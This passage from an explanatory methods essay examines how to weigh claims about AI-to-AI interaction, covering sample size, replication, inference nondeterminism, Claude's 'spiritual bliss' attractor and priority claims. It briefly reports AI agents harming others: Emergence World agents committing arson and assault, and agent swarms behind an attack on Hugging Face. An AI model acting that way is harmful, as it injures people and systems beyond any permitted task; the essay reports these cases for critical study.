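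A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a study has *n* agents in total, with *m* in each run, and the results of any two agents in the same run have a correlation of *r*. If all the agents were independent, the variance of their average would be σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance for a single agent. The correlation multiplies this by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. The agents are therefore worth only as much as

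*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones.

| Agents in total | Runs | Correlation *r* | Worth this many independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.8 | 6.1 |

When agents are very similar, adding more of them to the same run provides almost no new information. With a correlation of 0.8, even a million agents in one run provide no more information than 1.25 independent agents. Five separate groups of ten provide about five times as much information as one group, because each run starts afresh. The same arithmetic applies to messages. Two hundred messages from one conversation may all contain "red broken" because the first few did.

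In most fields the correlations are modest. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which uses the same correction for students taught in groups, reports that most fall between 0 and 0.2. Agents that talk to each other can be much more alike. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss contested topics for ten rounds, using three small open models. In 53 of 108 group runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended on the same side. If the winning side varies from run to run, asking all 25 agents which side they are on is hardly more informative than asking one.

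The 108 runs weren't fully independent either, because Fadel and colleagues reused each opening round for three different communication networks, leaving only 36 separate starting points. That was a sensible way to compare the networks, but the interval around 53 out of 108 should be wider than it would be for 108 unrelated runs.

The correlation depends on what the investigators measure. For Zheng and colleagues' personality questionnaire it was close to zero, and even their highest estimate would have cut the value of eight agents only to that of about four. A study with a single run can't estimate the correlation, because without a second run it can't show whether the agents' similarity comes from their shared history or from how copies of that model always behave. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends, as a safe default for experiments in engineering and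 computing, reducing each run to one number, such as the share of agents that adopted the abbreviation, and doing the statistics on those numbers. It suggests at least 10 runs and describes 30 as comfortable.

Repeating a run many times is feasible for some fairly large simulations. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated technology forum that the investigators ran 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, changing only the random seed. This gave them an interval for every measurement, which earlier single-run simulations couldn't provide. Thirty repetitions may not be feasible for a town like those in Emergence World.

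The number of separate observations also depends on how broad the claim is. Thirty fresh conversations between two copies of Claude are thirty observations of what Claude does in that set-up, but they cover only one chatbot if the claim is about chatbots in general. This matters because copies of a model can become more alike without any contact. In Fadel and colleagues' control runs, agents that saw only their own earlier replies still lost an average of 44% of the variance in their opinions. More runs of the same model would make the estimate for that model more precise, but they wouldn't test whether other models do the same.

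### The conversations nobody reports

If an oddity turns up in 5% of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 conversations is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.64. A hobbyist who runs 20 conversations and posts the strangest one will have something to post more often than not. Few hobbyists are looking for one particular oddity. If ten unrelated ones would each be worth a post, and each occurs in 5% of conversations, then about 40% of conversations contain at least one.

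To judge how common the behaviour is, a reader needs to know how many conversations the hobbyist started, and preferably what they would have counted as striking before seeing any of the results.

The same arithmetic makes rare behaviours easy to miss. If a shorthand develops in 5% of conversations, five conversations have a 77% chance of containing none, and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A sceptic who tries five times without success has hardly tested the claim. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this problem for companies that test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to answer billions. Requests differ in how likely they are to trigger a behaviour. If request *i* does so with probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the chance of at least one occurrence is

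1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*),

which can approach certainty even if every *p<sub>i</sub>* is tiny. A behaviour that never appeared in testing may therefore be real when users report it.

Selection also happens between people, where it is harder to see. Suppose a thousand hobbyists each run five conversations, and a shorthand develops in 5% of all conversations. Each hobbyist has about a 1 in 860 chance of seeing it in three or more of their five, but there is a 69% chance that at least one of the thousand will. That person may report every conversation honestly and still announce a rate of at least 60%, which is at least twelve times the true rate. The exact confidence interval for three out of five doesn't include 5%, because it is calculated as if readers would have heard about the study whatever its result.

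### Why small published effects tend to shrink

Journals filter results too, usually by statistical significance. In a study with five pairs and five controls, a difference must be at least 80 percentage points to be significant. Suppose pairs develop a shorthand 40% of the time and lone models 10% of the time, a true difference of 30 points. Such a study would get a significant result only about 5% of the time, and the average difference reported in those cases would be 82 points. Every significant result would exaggerate the effect, even if nobody had cheated or miscalculated. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* describes the threshold as a guaranteed minimum effect size, since the filter discards everything below it.

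A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, simulated medical trials with a true effect of medium size. The average statistically significant estimate was 1.13 times the true effect with 80% power, 2.1 times with 20% power and 2.9 times with 10% power. These figures are for differences between averages, so they don't carry over exactly to counts of conversations, but the pattern is the same.

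Effects found in real studies also tend to shrink when the studies are repeated. For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues repeated studies from 164 papers, mostly with much larger samples than they needed to detect the original effects. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. They expected some of the decline, because they chose only positive results to repeat. The papers they tested are about people and date from 2009 to 2018, so 49% isn't an estimate for AI-to-AI interaction, where repeating an experiment can be much easier but the models keep changing.

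Readers can't judge a study by its sample size alone. *Challenging the N-Heuristic* pooled replication projects in psychology and found that the original sample size did not correlate with whether a result replicated (−0.02), while the original effect size correlated weakly (0.21). One plausible reason is that researchers use larger samples when they expect smaller effects. So a big difference in a small study may deserve more attention than a faint one in a big study, though the true difference is probably smaller than the reported one.

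### Weighing a small study

Bayes' rule is a way to combine a study with what was already known. In odds form, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true, as judged before the study. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. At prior odds of 1 to 4, a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds to 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%.

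The prior should reflect what models can do in late 2026. A few years ago, it was reasonable to doubt strongly that two chatbots would develop a useful convention without help, and to suspect a mistake when somebody reported one. Since then, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the agents behind the attack on Hugging Face have sustained days of coordinated work that no human directed. Models with that ability can surely shorten "the red cup with the broken handle". Doubts about the invented study should therefore focus on where the shorthand came from and what caused it.

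The worked example raises two such doubts. The first is whether having a partner made any difference. Even odds seem fair, because a repetitive task might lead a lone model to abbreviate too. The second is whether the researcher or the prompt introduced the shorthand. People often get involved, as they did on Moltbook, so the odds that neither introduced it might be 2 to 1. Someone else could choose different numbers, but writing them down shows where people disagree.

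The study found the behaviour in three of five pairs and none of five lone models, which is some evidence that the partner matters. If the partner matters, and every combination of the two rates is equally likely, the probability of this result is 1/36, or 0.028. If the partner doesn't matter, and every shared rate is equally likely, the probability is 0.0076. The likelihood ratio is 3.7, which raises the probability that the partner matters from 50% to 79%. A higher ratio is easy to get, but less trustworthy, if the rates are guessed after seeing the result. For example, assuming 60% for pairs and 10% for lone models, against 30% for both, gives a ratio of 9.

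The result doesn't address the second doubt, whether somebody interfered. If the researcher had trimmed the messages, or if only the pairs' prompt had asked for abbreviations, the pairs would still show a shorthand and the controls wouldn't. Complete records would help here. Suppose the exported chats and system prompts have a 95% chance of looking clean if nobody interfered, and a 10% chance if somebody did. Clean records then have a likelihood ratio of 9.5, which raises the odds that nobody interfered from 2:1 to 19:1.

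| Evidence | Partner mattered | Nobody introduced it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Three of five pairs, none of five controls | 79% | 67% | 52% |
| Nine of 15 pairs, none of 15 controls | 99.7% | 67% | 66% |
| Three of five, none of five, and clean records | 79% | 95% | 75% |

(The last column multiplies the other two, which assumes that the two doubts are unrelated.)

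Tripling the study almost eliminates the doubt about the partner but leaves the overall probability at 66%. More runs can't raise it above 67% while the records are missing. Publishing the records of the original ten sessions would help more and take almost no effort. If a study already had complete records but a suspiciously small control group, adding runs would be more useful.

The likelihood ratio also has to account for how the study came to anyone's attention. For the rate claim, if a shorthand develops in either 60% or 5% of conversations, seeing one in at least three of five conversations is nearly 600 times as likely at 60%. But if a reader hears about the result only because one of a thousand hobbyists happened to get it, the relevant evidence is that at least one of them did. That is practically certain at 60% and 69% likely at 5%, so the ratio is only about 1.5. The same hobbyist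 could restore most of the lost evidence by running ten more conversations and reporting them all. If six developed a shorthand, that result would be more than 90,000 times as likely at 60% as at 5%.

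## Replication: whether others can obtain the behaviour again

If the researcher in the invented study runs ten more conversations, all ten will use the same prompts, the same chatbot and the same idea of what counts as a shorthand as the original. Another team may change any of these, on purpose or without noticing, so what its result implies depends on which of them it kept the same.

### Five ways to try again

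| What the second team does | If the result holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reanalyses the same logs | The first team counted and calculated correctly | The analysis was wrong or hung on a debatable choice, but the events in the logs still happened |
| Reruns the same code on the same model | The behaviour wasn't a fluke of one batch | The behaviour may be rare, or the model may have changed |
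| Rewords the prompts | The behaviour doesn't depend on one phrasing | The finding may hold only for the original wording |
| Switches to other models | The behaviour isn't peculiar to one model | It isn't general, but the first model may still do it |
| Tests the same idea with a new design | The explanation has support beyond one set-up | The explanation may be wrong, or the new design may measure something else |

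Rerunning a study's code also reproduces any errors in it. A second team running Bin Tareaf's naming-game program would have seen conventions form suspiciously fast every time, because the program showed every agent the names in the same order.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour even when the information stays the same. Bin Tareaf compared changes that only presented the same information differently, such as putting a persona in bullet points, with changes to the information itself. Presentation changes shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and information changes did so in 56 of 111. Most models therefore behaved much the same after most rewordings, but one model cooperated 58 percentage points less when two actions swapped places in a list. Some of the PIMMUR reproductions made simple deletions and others rebuilt the experiment, so what a failure means depends on which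 kind of reproduction it was.

Failing to reproduce a behaviour in a newer model doesn't refute a finding about an older one. If last year's chatbot developed a shorthand and this year's doesn't, both results can be correct. The old finding is then a poor guide to current chatbots, but showing that it was wrong would require testing the old model.

### Why the same set-up gives different results

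Random sampling is the easiest obstacle to remove. Researchers can fix the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator, or set the temperature to zero so that the software always picks the highest-scoring token. Neither method guarantees identical text. A seed controls the sampling but not the calculation of the scores, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports different outputs between runs even at temperature zero.

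The scores can change because computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001.

A chatbot's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, because servers process requests from many users in batches and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Rounding makes the total depend on this order, but it doesn't cause variation by itself, since a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order gets the same answer every time. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified changing batch sizes as the main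 cause of the variation in September 2025.

The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens have almost the same score, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "eggs" in one run and "butter" in another, after which the rest of the text may also differ.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt through the small model Qwen3-8B at temperature zero, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output differed from the original from the 58th token onwards. In batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts, and in a mixed batch of 128, it matched the original. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that batching can change an output but not how often it does.

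Long conversations are harder to repeat exactly because rounding has more chances to change a token. Suppose it changes one token in 10,000. A 100-token answer would then come out identical 99% of the time, but a conversation of 60 messages with 200 tokens each would come out identical only 30% of the time (0.9999<sup>12,000</sup>).

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes exact repeatability as a tractable engineering problem. Engineers can make the order in which numbers are added independent of the batch, which slows the computation somewhat, but someone who uses a company's chatbot can't make that change. Most claims about AI-to-AI interaction don't need identical text, since a shorthand that appears only when the 58th token is "eggs" is hardly a tendency of the model. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that numerical differences may also affect results above temperature zero,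 but the practical answer there is also to compare rates over many runs.

More runs don't help when the model has changed. A company can update a chatbot without changing its name, or edit a system prompt that users never see. Models can also become unavailable. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) has no results for Qwen3 235B on one of its safety tests because the service they used retired the model on 9 October 2026. Someone with enough hardware could still run Qwen3 235B because its weights are public, but outsiders can't run a retired model whose weights are private.

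If agents have internet access, the same search may also return different pages a month later, possibly including news stories about the original experiment. Researchers can avoid this by saving the pages the agents read and serving the saved copies in later runs.

### Claude talking to Claude

The best-known case of a repeated interaction pattern comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report released with the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or "silence". Anthropic called this end state the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is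 a state that a system tends to move towards from many starting points.

Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalled that basically all of them followed the same path. This consistency is far stronger evidence of a tendency than a single striking transcript.

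The finding also depends on the two copies of Opus 4 having to keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns, with plenty of gratitude but usually no spiritual phase.

Opus 4 also reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. Open invitations to talk freely therefore weren't necessary for the state, though they probably made it more common.

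| | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 | Several generations of Claude | Seven models from six companies |
| Conversations | 200 | 200 per model | 5 per model |
| Published prompt | Two phrases, as examples | One sentence, which varied in wording | Full text |
| Sign of spiritual bliss | A description, with no exact threshold | Capital-letter affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis | The last two of six phases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
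| Result | Most conversations | 32% for Opus 4.1, none from the 4.5 generation on | Four of the seven models |

Anthropic reran the conversations for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. The older Claude Sonnet 4 still talked mainly about consciousness in 72% of conversations, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview did so in fewer than 5%. The newer models got stuck in other ways. Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emojis in 66% of conversations, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a circular discussion of why the conversation couldn't end.

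For Opus 4 itself, *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on the newer system card, gives a figure of about 35%, read off the chart. The earlier figure of 90–100% measured something different, since a conversation can turn to consciousness early on and still spend most of its time on something else. The prompts also differed, so the lower figure is not evidence that the original count was wrong.

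Lopez-Sola and colleagues tried to produce the state in models from other companies. Two copies of each model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!", after a prompt that invited them to explore whatever "calls to you". Copies of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the spiritual phases before the halfway point and stayed in them. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Five conversations per model give only a rough idea of how often each model reaches the state, but they show that it isn't confined to Claude.

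The result for Sonnet 4.5 conflicts with Anthropic's statement that the spiritual ending disappeared with the 4.5 generation. The different prompts or definitions could be responsible. The last of the six phases, "symbolic compression", covers very short or repetitive text. Lopez-Sola and colleagues knew that drawn-out farewells can look like this, so they counted the phase only if the conversation had already passed through a fairly advanced one. Even so, a philosophical conversation that dwindled to single emojis might count as spiritual bliss under their definition and as an emoji exchange under Anthropic's. The two teams could check whether their definitions differ in this way by judging each other's existing transcripts.

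Inaccurate summaries of the original can also lead later teams to test for the wrong result. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) states that over 90% of the conversations progressed towards a symbolic, highly compressed ending. Anthropic's figure of 90–100% refers to the early talk of consciousness, and the card says only that "most" conversations reached the cosmic themes. A team that found the symbolic ending in 60% of conversations might therefore wrongly report a failure to replicate. *Mapping Claude's Spiritual Bliss Attractor*, a forum post, claims the same pattern in 1,500 conversations across three model architectures, but that number deserves little weight until someone checks it against the transcripts.

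Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the drift as a small bias that grows as each copy responds to the other. If a leaning towards spiritual language grows by 10% per turn, it is 17 times as strong after 30 turns. If it shrinks by 5% per turn in a newer version, about a fifth is left after the same number of turns. On this account, a minor change in training could remove the drift completely, so its absence from newer models is no reason to doubt the older transcripts.

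#### The same idea in other designs

Ko and Geiping tested the broader idea that each model's conversations tend to end up in their own typical region. They had copies of a model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and converted each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When plotted, different models' conversations started close together and then separated. The conversations ended in similar regions when Ko and Geiping repeated some debates with three random seeds, and also when they removed the instructions to argue for or against.

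Their main measure of separation is less convincing. For models A and B, it divides the average squared distance between the two models' final messages by the spread of A's own. Writing *W* for each model's spread and *D* for the distance between their centres, this works out as

*S* = (*D*² + *W<sub>A</sub>* + *W<sub>B</sub>*) / *W<sub>A</sub>*.

Ko and Geiping point out that *S* is above 1 for every model, but it must be even if *D* is zero. Two models with equally scattered messages around the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight published scores are below 2. The repeated debates are better evidence than the score. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also provide some support. From turn 20 on, the model's identity accounted for 72% of the variation along one dimension of their embeddings, although that dimension captured only a small part of the overall variation.

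*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) is less closely related to the Claude conversations. The study used prompts to keep GPT, Claude and Gemini models focused on their own processing, and the models reliably described subjective experience. This makes the early talk of consciousness in the Claude conversations less surprising. But the prompts induced the state, and the effect was stronger in newer models, whereas the spiritual ending faded from newer versions of Claude. The study supports a connection between self-reference and such reports, but not the claim that two models will end up in a state of bliss.

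### Semantic collapse

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern that doesn't depend on a particular topic. In the standard set-up, three copies of a model talked with no task, assigned role or reward. In each round the copies spoke in random order, and another model chose who received each message. Kong and colleagues ran this three times, for 1,000 rounds each time, with each of five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

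The paper embedded the text of each block of ten rounds and compared it with the first block. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. In the first version of the paper, which covered nine long runs of three older models, the second half of a run had an average similarity of 0.75 to its beginning, compared with 0.29 for Reddit discussions. The models kept introducing new words but hardly moved on to new subjects.

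"Collapse" is a rather strong word for this, because a conversation can stay near its starting point without becoming narrower. Kong and colleagues also measured the variety within each ten-round stretch, and it did decline, but in the revised version they report that the measures of meaning generally levelled off after some initial changes. "The conversation soon stops exploring" would be a safer description. A comparison with equal amounts of text from six Reddit threads on matching topics supports it, because the people ranged more widely.

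The researchers then tried thirteen kinds of intervention to restore variety, most of them in runs of 200 rounds, with three runs per condition for each model. They changed the temperature and the prompts, removed the memory, mixed different models and injected random noise. None of this reliably helped. Training a model to be more diverse did make separate runs less alike, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense words.

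Three runs per condition are enough to detect a dramatic recovery, and none appeared, but they could easily miss a modest improvement. The first version also corrected for 62 comparisons, so a single intervention would have needed a *p* value below about 0.0008 to count as significant. Because the results were consistent across models, none of these methods is likely to be a simple cure, but some may help a little. Kong and colleagues wrote in the first version that the interventions "all fail", then softened this in the revision to say that they don't "reliably restore" variety.

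A single model talking to itself levelled off too, so the lack of new subjects does not depend on interaction and is not emergent in that sense, despite the "Multi-LLM Systems" in the title. Partners did add vocabulary, which could make a group's conversation look more inventive than it was.

The pattern persisted in newer models, unlike Claude's spiritual ending. The models also stayed recognisable, so two models can both stop exploring and still end up writing differently. A classifier choosing among five candidate authors gave the correct one an average probability of 97% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 99% for Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 20% by chance.

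Kong and colleagues carried out all these repetitions themselves. They have published their code and the numbers behind their charts, so another team can rerun the experiment, but the full simulation data are available only on request. The team would also first need to find out which model was used for an analysis of internal activity. The two versions of the paper give the same counts for it, but the first attributes them to Llama 3.1 8B and the second to Llama 3 8B.

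### What an exploratory report should release

| Release | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Full logs of every run, including discarded ones | Readers can't recount the successes or judge how unusual the published transcript is |
| All prompts, tool descriptions and opening messages, plus the instructions to any model that judged the results | A failed repetition may mean only that the wording or the definition differed |
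| Exact model version, the service that ran it and the date of each run | The second team may test a different model with the same name |
| Temperature, length limits, memory and other settings | A limit on message length may itself lead to abbreviations |
| The stopping rule | Seven turns and thirty turns can lead to different conclusions, as they did for Opus 4 |
| Every human intervention, with its time | Other people may leave out the step that produced the behaviour |
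| Saved copies of web pages and files that the agents read | Later agents may respond to different information |

Lopez-Sola and colleagues come close to this standard for their set-up. They print the prompt and mention that replies had a 400-token limit on Anthropic's own service but not elsewhere. This difference is easy to overlook and could affect comparisons between Claude and the other models.

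For two browser chats, the whole replication package may take an hour to assemble. Logs from larger projects may include sensitive material, such as private messages from agents' owners or working instructions for an attack. Researchers can remove these passages, mark where they did so and let a trusted outsider compare the edited logs with the originals. The report should also mention any records that no longer exist. A finding can still be true if the system prompt is missing, though it is harder to test.

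Running a model with public weights avoids some of the problems. Bin Tareaf ran all twelve models on a single consumer graphics card and recorded the numerical precision of each, so other people can use the same models for as long as they keep the files. Researchers studying a commercial chatbot can't do this, so they have even more reason to save everything while the chatbot is still available.

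### Preregistration and open exploration

Researchers preregister a study by filing their prediction, measurements and analysis before they collect the data. They can't then change what counts as a shorthand after reading the transcripts, or keep adding conversations until the result looks good. This is valuable in studies of AI-to-AI interaction because a long conversation contains so many things they could count.

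Nobody could have preregistered the spiritual bliss finding, because nobody knew to look for it. Anthropic's researcher had prepared software to sort the conversations by topic and mood, without specifying which topics should appear. Requiring a prediction first would have delayed the report or prevented its publication, and models may become unavailable before a slow study is finished.

Even a carefully planned study can miss the most useful test. Bin Tareaf's benchmark has a public registration, but its original variations didn't include the shuffled lists of names. The idea for those came from reading transcripts, and the results overturned the study's explanation that agents agreed without any negotiation, a mistake that would have remained under the original plan.

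It makes sense to explore first, publish the logs labelled "exploratory", and preregister the next round. New conversations are easy to generate, so there is little reason to test an idea on the same transcripts that suggested it. If the model has been retired, researchers can still set aside part of the data. With 200 conversations, they could read 50, write a definition of the behaviour, and only then apply it to the other 150. This guards against a definition tailored to a few striking examples, though it can't show whether the behaviour persists when the prompt changes.

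The plan for the second round of the invented study could fit in a paragraph. The researcher would run 20 new pairs and 20 solo controls for exactly 30 rounds each, using the published prompts and a named version of the chatbot. A phrase would count as shorthand if it had at most two words, replaced a longer description and appeared in at least five later messages. Someone who didn't know which sessions were pairs would count the shorthands, using files that listed the messages without their senders. The researcher would report all 40 sessions and put any other findings from them in the next exploratory report.

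## Priority: whether it is the first case

Suppose the shorthand appears again in the second round of the invented study. The title still calls it the "first documented emergent protocol", but more conversations can't show that it was first, because that depends on what others have already documented. The researcher can support the claim only by searching for earlier cases and finding none.

A search that finds no earlier report is stronger evidence that a case is the first if the search was thorough. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone has already reported a shorthand between chatbots. If a quick search would find an existing report 60% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 62%. If a careful search would find one 95% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to 17%.

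### Four kinds of "first"

| First to... | What the researcher would be claiming | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Occur | No two models had ever developed a shorthand | Any older log that contains one, even if nobody had read it |
| Be noticed | Nobody had reported a shorthand | An older paper, forum post or news story |
| Be measured | Nobody had counted how often it happens | An older study with a count |
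| Fit a narrow description | Nobody had reported one between these two chatbots, with these twenty objects | An older report that matches every detail |

It is almost impossible to know when a behaviour first occurred between two models, because nobody reads most of the logs of their exchanges. If models develop a shorthand in even 1% of long exchanges, some company probably logged an example years ago.

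Medicine has the same problem. In August 2020, doctors in Hong Kong reported the first confirmed case of a person catching COVID-19 twice. Other doctors had suspected reinfections, but a second positive test could have come from remnants of the first infection. The Hong Kong team sequenced the virus from both episodes and found two different strains. Other people had quite possibly been reinfected earlier without confirmation. *Changes in the Scientific Information Environment During the COVID-19 Pandemic* uses this report to argue that researchers must balance being first against being accurate, since an early report can leave important questions open. For example, one patient couldn't show how common reinfection was.

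Different people can also be first at different things. *The Nobel Prize of Physiology or Medicine, 1923* covers the dispute over insulin. In 1921 Nicolae Paulescu, in Bucharest, published experiments showing that a pancreatic extract lowered the blood sugar of dogs. Frederick Banting and his colleagues in Toronto successfully treated a patient in early 1922, and Banting shared the Nobel Prize with John Macleod in 1923. Paulescu was ahead in publishing the effect in dogs and the Toronto team in developing a usable treatment, so who discovered insulin depends on what counts as the discovery.

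The sociologist Robert Merton, who studied disputes over priority, argued that it is normal for several scientists to make the same discovery independently. This should be even more common with chatbots, because thousands of people can use the same model in the same week.

Vale and Hyman (2016), in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide priority into disclosure, when a discovery becomes public, and validation, when other scientists assess it. A dated forum post is good evidence of disclosure, but it doesn't show whether the claim has been validated, and a person can be the first to disclose something that turns out to be wrong.

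### Adding qualifiers until the claim is true

Almost any study is the first of its kind if the description is narrow enough. Suppose there are 1,000 earlier studies of conversations between models, and each detail in a description (the model, the task, the number of agents and so on) fits one study in ten. If the details are unrelated, the chance that no earlier study matches all *k* of them is

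(1 − 0.1<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>1000</sup>.

The chance that no earlier study matches all the details is practically zero with two details, 37% with three, and 90% with four. A researcher who keeps adding details will soon have a true "first", whether or not the study found anything new. New models make this even easier, since whoever tests a model on its release day is probably the first to do so.

A qualifier in a claim to be first is useful if the result would be different, or would matter less, without it. "First shorthand between models from different companies" might be a useful claim, because copies of one model may be able to guess each other's abbreviations. "First shorthand about household objects" probably isn't, unless there is some reason to think models develop shorthand differently for household objects than for other subjects.

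Scientists often soften a claim to be first with phrases like "to the best of our knowledge", which *On Publication Strategies. Another Advice to a Beginning Scientist* describes as typical of competitive publishing. This is honest, but of little use to readers unless the researchers also explain how they searched. *On Publication Strategies* also notes that James Watson and Francis Crick didn't use the word "first" in their paper on the structure of DNA. *Building better citation practices in public health research* advises students not to justify a study by claiming that nobody has done it before, since a gap in the literature isn't by itself a reason to fill it.

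### Emergence World and the agent that voted for its own removal

According to the business news site Verdict, the company Emergence described an event in its first series of simulated towns as the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate".

Each of the five worlds in that 15-day series had ten agents with the same roles, rules and tools, and the worlds differed only in the models behind the agents.

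| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days |
| Mixed (all four models) | 352 or 237 | 3 |

The company's blog post, *Emergence World*, reports 352 violations in the mixed world, but the breakdown by agent in its paper of the same name adds up to 237. The paper also gives two counts of the fires set by an agent called Flora, 28 in that breakdown and 56 in a narrative in the appendix. These discrepancies don't affect the broad contrast between the worlds, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

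Emergence ran each configuration several times but didn't say how many, and it published one run of each that it considered representative. It reports that the figures varied between runs but the general character of each world stayed the same. This makes the contrast between the worlds more credible than a single run of each would, although readers can't check the reported consistency without the other runs. They also can't tell whether the self-termination happened in one mixed world out of two or one out of ten.

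The agent was Mira, who ran on Gemini in the mixed world. Mira and Flora, another Gemini agent, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the paper's breakdown. According to the blog post, governance and relationships in the world then broke down, and Mira cast the decisive vote for her own removal. In her diary, she called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

The built-in rules allowed removal by vote. A proposal passed if 70% of the agents supported it, and an automated administrator then carried it out. If all ten agents were still alive, at least six others must have supported Mira's removal. "Choosing to self-terminate" leaves out the vote and the administrator's role, so the blog post's own description, "voluntarily participating in its own termination", is more accurate.

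Arson and assault were also named tools. Emergence prohibited both, but the arson tool's description read "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The system prompt also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's influence, with a warning that violence was criminal. On the scale from commanded to open, these crimes belong with behaviour that a tool or a reward makes easy. Mira's vote was less prompted. The rule made it possible, but the system prompt gave agents an ultimate goal that included living and thriving, and a vote for removal went against that goal.

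Since Emergence has released the logs of the published runs, including the votes, others can check that Mira's vote happened. The claim that it was the first case is much weaker. The paper doesn't mention the vote, and the blog post calls it a "milestone" without describing any search for earlier cases.

Whether there are earlier cases depends on how the behaviour is described. If "self-terminate" covers any AI agent that ends its own activity, then the copies of Claude Opus 4 that ended their conversations in 2025 are a mild precedent. Some of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied removed their own ability to act. In the 2000s, Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey had already proposed software agents that destroy themselves for the good of a larger system, and called this apoptosis, after the programmed death of cells. A language-model agent that casts the deciding vote for its own removal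 from a simulated town may well be new, but that is a much narrower claim than the one in the news.

Verdict reported that Emergence's chief executive, Satya Nitta, also called the project the "first truly long horizon study". It ran for longer than Smallville (up to seven simulated days) and Project Sid (four hours). But the AI Village, which Kozobarich describes in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, started in 2025 and was still going more than a year later. Its researchers gave several agents their own computers, memory files and a group chat. The AI Village has no town hall or police station, so Nitta's claim could hold if it were limited to studies with that kind of setting, but "truly" doesn't specify that limit.

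#### The case for the platform

The overstated "first" is no reason to dismiss the project. Emergence's researchers argue in the paper that most tests of agents resemble exams, with a short task and a score, whereas companies will run agents for weeks alongside other companies' agents. Small habits can accumulate, and agents may respond to each other in ways that a test of one model can't show. The researchers therefore want safety tests to cover the whole system, including the population of agents and the environment.

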